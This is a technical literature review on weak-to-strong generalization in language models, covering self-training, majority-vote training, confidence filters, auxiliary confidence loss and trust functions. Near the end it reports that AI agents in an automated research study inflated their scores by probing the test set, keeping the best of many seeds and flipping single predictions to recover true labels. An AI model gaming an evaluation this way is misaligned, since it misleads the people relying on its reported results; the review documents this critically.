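In *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*, Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) found that self-training made students less accurate. They trained Qwen 1.5 models on eight tasks at once, including maths, fact-checking and planning. In each experiment, a larger student model trained on a smaller model's labels, then relabelled all the questions. A new student trained on those new labels got fewer questions right than the first student. Combining the weak labels with the first student's labels worked better than using the student's labels alone, but no better than using the weak labels alone.

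Zhou and colleagues blame overconfidence and a lack of variety in the student's answers. Their evidence for overconfidence is that the first student got some questions wrong even though its supervisor had labelled them correctly. Ordinary mistakes could produce the same pattern, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

The result conflicts with stage two less than it appears to, because in both papers training on all of a student's answers failed to help. Zhou and colleagues relabelled every question and describe no confidence filter for that experiment. When Shi and colleagues removed their second filter, three of the four students got worse and the fourth stayed the same. The mixed data also differ, because sets A and B contain different questions, while Zhou and colleagues combined two sets of labels for the same questions.

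Their own remedy relies more on the weak labels. They train a classifier to distinguish labels on which the supervisor and student agree from student labels that differ from the supervisor's, then use it to select which weak labels to keep. A fresh student trains first on all the weak labels and then on the selected ones. With the 0.5B supervisor, this raised PGR from about 30% to about 50%, though the 7B student improved little.

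Research on reinforcement learning shows that longer self-training can make a model's answers more consistent even when they are wrong. In *majority-vote training*, a model answers each question many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a given question, this drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a 7B Qwen model was trained this way on competition maths. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster than under training with true labels, but accuracy did not improve to match.

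Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote training worked only for Qwen models with extra maths pretraining. A general 3B Qwen model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the same risk. It lists several safeguards, such as intervening when correct answers start to disappear from the votes, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

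Stage two is less prone to this kind of collapse because the student labels the discarded questions only once and the final model trains for only two epochs. This leaves no long loop in which each vote reinforces the next, though repeating the procedure for many rounds would create one.

Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues is closer to the problem with set B. They replaced some of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error that passes a consistency filter. Most models performed well when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models still improved on maths and science at 70%, but Llama models got worse at 50% and above, and on maths a Llama model fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones. The Llama models were smaller and trained with reinforcement learning, so these proportions may not apply to a fine-tuned 70B model.

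### Why wrong votes sometimes do little harm

Training on majority answers can work well even when many of them are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way a training update combines the gradients from many questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a single wrong label has little effect. Wrong labels do harm when many of them push the model in the same direction.

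They measure the part of an update that points away from the correct direction, relative to the size of the correct update. As the batch grows, this ratio approaches

ε · (s_e / s_g) · √(ρ_e / ρ_g)

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority answer, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the error and the correct gradient on one question. The terms ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors and the correct gradients, respectively, line up across questions. If the errors do not line up at all, ρ_e is zero and so is the ratio, however common the errors are.

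To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of the true rewards in two ways. Random changes left the direction of the expected update intact (its cosine with the correct update was about 1). Changes chosen by a shared rule based on answer length lowered the cosine to 0.29. The errors from majority voting on maths problems behaved like the random changes.

This supports the idea behind set B, but only if the student's errors differ from question to question. If the student has learned from its supervisor to misread a certain phrase, it may well make the same error on all questions with that phrase.

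True labels also remained better than majority votes for training. In Wilson and colleagues' main experiment, majority voting over 64 answers got 74.7% of MATH questions right before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes, and 84.5% after training on true labels. They also found that labels from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave much less of the correct update. Stage two uses frozen labels too, although they may affect fine-tuning on worked solutions differently.

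### Two missing comparisons

Shi and colleagues set out to reduce overfitting to weak labels, but they never measure how many errors the student copies. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the student copies less, because it may have improved on other questions. A direct test would count how often the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor. The ceiling model could serve as a comparison because it never trained on the weak labels. If the student matched the supervisor's wrong answers more often than the ceiling model did, that would suggest copying.

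Shi and colleagues also never test whether the strong model needs the weak labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) cites earlier work in which models improved after fine-tuning on their own majority answers. Shi and colleagues could have prompted the pretrained strong model with a few worked examples, kept the answers it gave consistently, and trained it on those. If that student did as well as the stage-two student, the weak supervisor's thousands of labels would have added little beyond what a few examples can provide.

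## Other ways to limit the harm from wrong weak labels

Filtering and relabelling change the training data but not the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so training still pushes the student towards every label that remains. In 2023, Burns and colleagues instead kept all the weak labels and changed the loss, so that a student could keep an answer that its label contradicted.

### Letting the student overrule a label

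For a yes-or-no question x, let f(x) be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and f_w(x) the probability that the weak supervisor gives to it. The *auxiliary confidence loss* is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂ₜ(x))

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The term f̂ₜ(x) is the student's own prediction converted to 1 (yes) if f(x) exceeds a threshold t, and to 0 (no) otherwise. Burns and colleagues set t so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". The weight α rises from 0 to 0.5 (0.75 for the largest students) over the first fifth of training.

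This is the same as training on one blended target, (1 − α)·f_w(x) + α·f̂ₜ(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a 30% chance and the student's hardened answer is "yes". With α at 0.75, the target for "yes" is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. Once α reaches one half, the blended target never favours the supervisor's answer over the student's. The weak labels therefore influence the student mainly at the start, and the rest of the run is close to self-training.

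With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training. The student's agreement with the supervisor also fell, mostly on questions that the supervisor got wrong. When the gap between the models was large, using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training added about 15 points of PGR under plain training but only about 5 with the confidence loss, because there was less overfitting left to prevent.

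The rule that half of each batch counts as "yes" works only for tasks with a few possible answers, so this loss can't directly replace the filter used on worked maths solutions.

### Earlier filters

Burns and colleagues also tried a confidence filter, which kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident, but they did not find it promising. On tasks where guessing gives 50% accuracy, the filter helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. These tests were preliminary and the filter was very strict, but they fit fairly well with the later results, in which stage one helped most in maths, where most supervisors were poor, and did little on science questions, where the supervisor already scored 83.8%.

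In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) put each question to the supervisor in several forms, with the options reordered or the wording changed. One method, filtering, trains on the half of the questions with the most consistent answers. The other, reweighting, keeps every question and gives more weight to answers that came up more often. Both usually beat plain training. When both methods used all the answers collected, filtering scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons and reweighting in five, even though reweighting throws no hard questions away.

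In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) propose a method for open-ended maths problems. Their strong model, Llama 2 70B, first answers each question itself, with four of the supervisor's solutions as examples in its prompt. They then fine-tune the model only on questions where its final answer matches the supervisor's. A mistake that the supervisor makes every time would pass a self-consistency filter, but it passes this filter only if the strong model makes the same mistake.

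Their second step uses the weak supervisor's errors. In one of their examples, Bob has ten roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The supervisor overlooks "twice" and answers 15, while the student's solutions agree on 25. Training then raises the probability of the student's solutions relative to the supervisor's. On GSM8K, with Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as the supervisor, the first step scored 26.99 points above plain training, and the second added 8.49.

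### Using weak labels only where the student is unsure

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) selects labels using the student's confidence, whereas stage one keeps the weak labels on questions where the supervisor is confident. The method trains a classifier to predict which questions the student answers correctly, using ARC, a set of school science questions with known answers. On the target task, the student trains on its own answer when the classifier gives that answer more than an 80% chance of being right, and on the weak label otherwise.

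They also move each remaining weak label towards the labels of similar questions. The adjusted label is 90% the original and 10% a weighted average of the labels in the batch, with more weight on questions whose internal representations are more similar. This can change which answer is more likely only when the supervisor was almost undecided, giving each answer a probability between about 44% and 56%.

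Like Shi and colleagues, this paper tested Qwen 1.8B supervising Qwen 14B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor scored 83.8% in both studies, and the ceilings were 93.4% and 93.5%.

| Experiment | Training | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Plain weak labels | 88.6% | 49.5% |
| Shi and colleagues | Stage one | 89.4% | 57.7% |
| Shi and colleagues | Stages one and two | 89.7% | 60.8% |
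| Lang, Huang and Li | Plain weak labels | 88.1% | 44.8% |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Auxiliary confidence loss | 89.5% | 59.4% |
| Lang, Huang and Li | Selective method | 90.6% | 70.8% |

The comparison is rough because the scores come from separate runs. The accuracy of plain training differs by half a point between the two papers, or about five points of PGR. SciQ has 1,000 test questions, so the standard error of each score is about one point of accuracy, or ten of PGR. There is therefore no clear difference between the two-stage method and the confidence loss, and the selective method's lead of nine questions over the two-stage method is at most weak evidence that it works better.

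The selective method also used the known ARC answers, which the two-stage method did not. When Lang, Huang and Li trained the student on the ARC data and all the weak labels, without selection, it reached a PGR of 64.4%, about three quarters of the way from plain training to the full selective method. Much of the selective method's gain may therefore come from extra supervision on related science questions.

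On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the confidence loss lowered PGR from 3.9% with plain training to −10.8% when GPT-2 was the supervisor. The selective method raised it to 14.9%. But the selective method would probably not work on the maths tasks. Given one question that the student can answer and one that it can't, the ARC-trained classifier ranks them correctly 89% of the time on SciQ but only 48% on GSM8K, which is no better than guessing. Training the classifier on GSM8K itself raised the GSM8K figure to only 69%.

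### Reading the supervisor's activations

A supervisor's answer can be wrong even when its output looks confident, so in *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi use the supervisor's internal activations to judge its answers. A *trust function* is a small neural network that takes the activations at the last token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. To train it, they need questions with known answers so that they can mark the supervisor's answers right or wrong. These questions can come from a related source. For general knowledge, they trained the function on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and then applied it to five other question sets.

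The student trains on the labels with the highest trust scores. The table compares its accuracy (in per cent) with its accuracy after training on the same number of labels chosen in other ways.

| Task and models | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo 2 1B to 13B | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
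| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

In three of the four rows, confident labels did slightly worse than randomly chosen ones. This is not direct evidence against stage one, because confidence here means the probability that the supervisor assigned to its own answer, not how often it repeated that answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not run self-consistency filtering in these comparisons. The trust function's advantage also varied, and for a 4B student on chess the confidence filter did better, at 36.9% against 35.4%.

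They also built a chain in which each trained student labels puzzles for a larger one. With a trust filter on the labels, the chain raised the 14B student from 44.1% to 48.2%, but without the filter it added only a point. In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried a similar chain without filtering, which helped on chess, slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. So the benefit of relabelling with a stronger student seems to depend heavily on how well one can filter its answers, as it did in stage two.

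#### Setting a threshold without trial and error

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also offer a way to choose the threshold automatically, which needs a small set of correctly labelled questions from the target task. For each threshold θ, let r(θ) be the share of wrong labels among the n(θ) calibration questions that pass. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of wrong labels at that threshold is no higher than

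U(θ) = r(θ) + √(log(1/δ) / (2n(θ)))

They choose the loosest threshold for which U(θ) is at most 10%. On their data this was 0.895, which kept 16.1% of the weak labels and held errors below 10%. If δ is 5%, at least 150 calibration questions must pass the threshold before the second term drops below 10%, even if all their labels are right. Strictly, the guarantee holds only for a threshold fixed in advance, not for the best of many.

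The same calculation would work with self-consistency confidence. But it controls the error rate of the labels, and a lower error rate doesn't always produce a better student. Llama 3's worst result on MATH came from the threshold with the most accurate labels.

### Do strong students need the hard questions?

Shi and colleagues attribute that result to the loss of hard and unusual questions, but their training set was also shrinking. Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the training set the same size in their trust-function experiments on chess. The trust function favoured puzzles with lower difficulty ratings. To test whether this explained its success, they drew random puzzles with the same mix of ratings. The weak labels on these puzzles were about as inaccurate as in an ordinary random sample. They also replaced the weak labels on the trusted puzzles with correct ones.

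| Training puzzles and labels | 1.7B student | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Random puzzles from the easier mix, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Trusted puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Trusted puzzles, correct labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, correct labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

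The easier mix alone raised the 1.7B and 4B students' scores by 2.7 points each, but lowered the 8B student's by 1.0 point and the 14B student's by 2.2. This gives Shi and colleagues' explanation some support, since a strong student may well have less to gain from easy questions. But the losses were small, and the trusted puzzles, which were just as easy but had much cleaner labels, more than made up for them.

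The last two rows remove almost all label errors from the comparison. The 14B student did 3.7 points better when trained on the easier, trusted puzzles than on random ones, while the 4B and 8B students did about a point worse. The trusted puzzles worked slightly better with the weak labels, probably because some of the supervisor's supposedly wrong moves were as good as the official solution. An easier training set therefore doesn't necessarily hurt a strong student.

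Burns and colleagues ran a related chess experiment using only correct labels. Models fine-tuned on easy puzzles improved on the test as a whole, but on puzzles rated above 2000, which are hard for most players, they did no better than before fine-tuning and sometimes slightly worse. Leaving out hard questions therefore does seem to hurt performance, mainly on hard test questions. But performance didn't collapse in either experiment as the Llama 3 student's did on MATH at the strictest threshold, which is one more reason to suspect that the shrinking training set caused that collapse. However, chess is a different task, and the strictest filter may have shifted the training set further toward easy questions.

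### Which errors a filter leaves behind

Self-consistency and trust functions both rank labels by how likely they are to be correct. Li and Cai's result on linear students gives a reason to doubt that this is quite the right criterion, because removing errors the student would not have inherited makes the labels more accurate without improving the student.

Burns and colleagues saw the same distinction in a simple test with linear classifiers on SciQ. When they flipped labels at random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When equally inaccurate labels came from a classifier that used some of the student's own features, the student barely improved on them. This is a problem for self-consistency filtering, which removes scattered mistakes but keeps repeated ones, because a student probably learns the repeated ones most easily.

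Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data isn't always enough to choose between supervisors. They construct two situations with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students. In one, the student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a lower squared error than that supervisor, and in the other it has a higher one. Distinguishing the two situations requires correct labels. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how many features the student has. The theorem does not cover filtering individual labels or fine-tuning a whole language model, but it suggests using a few correct labels to check the student as well as the filter.

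### What AI agents found

Most of these methods were tested on tasks that researchers chose to suit their ideas. Wen and colleagues at Anthropic compared a wider range of methods on chat preferences, using a 0.5B Qwen model to supervise a 4B one. They tuned four earlier methods by hand: plain training, training on confident weak labels, eliciting answers from the strong model without weak labels, and training the strong model to write critiques that help the supervisor judge. None of the four achieved a PGR above 0.23, while the best method found by their AI agents achieved 0.97.

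One of the agents' simpler methods reached 0.68 without discarding any examples. The student first trains for two epochs on the half of the examples where the supervisor is most confident, then for three more epochs on all the examples at half the learning rate. The idea is that the student learns the task from the cleaner labels, and the smaller steps then keep the noisy labels from undoing this. Like stage two, this method brings the doubtful questions back, but it keeps their original weak labels and does not restart from the pretrained model.

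Another method, which reached 0.75, discards half of the data. It gives priority to examples whose weak label matches the weak labels of examples that the strong model represents similarly. It also ranks labels on which the supervisor is about 89% confident above those on which it is nearly certain, on the theory that extreme confidence often comes from a shortcut.

These scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring on the test set as often as they liked. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in PGR to work out the true label. The comparison with the hand-tuned methods is also uneven, because two researchers spent seven days on those methods, while the agents had 800 hours of computing between them.

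Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods on production data with Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger model. This method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the strong model's own judgement. It had reached 0.78 in the small experiment, but here it added 0.5 points of accuracy, which is within the noise. They suspect they elicited the large model's preferences poorly because they asked it only for a one-letter choice between two replies.

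Wen and colleagues also had a maths task, in which the student judges whether a proposed solution is correct. The agents noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often the right one, which bears directly on Shi and colleagues' work. Wen and colleagues class relying on the most frequent answer as a shortcut, because it solves the task without using the weak supervisor or the strong model's abilities. They kept maths out of the main search partly for this reason.

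Self-consistency filtering relies on the same regularity. Shi and colleagues use it legitimately, since the votes come from the weak supervisor in stage one and the trained student in stage two. But their filter depends partly on a property of maths problems that is missing when the choice is between two chat replies. A supervisor that prefers longer replies will choose the longer one every time, and the filter can't distinguish those repeated answers from confident, correct ones.
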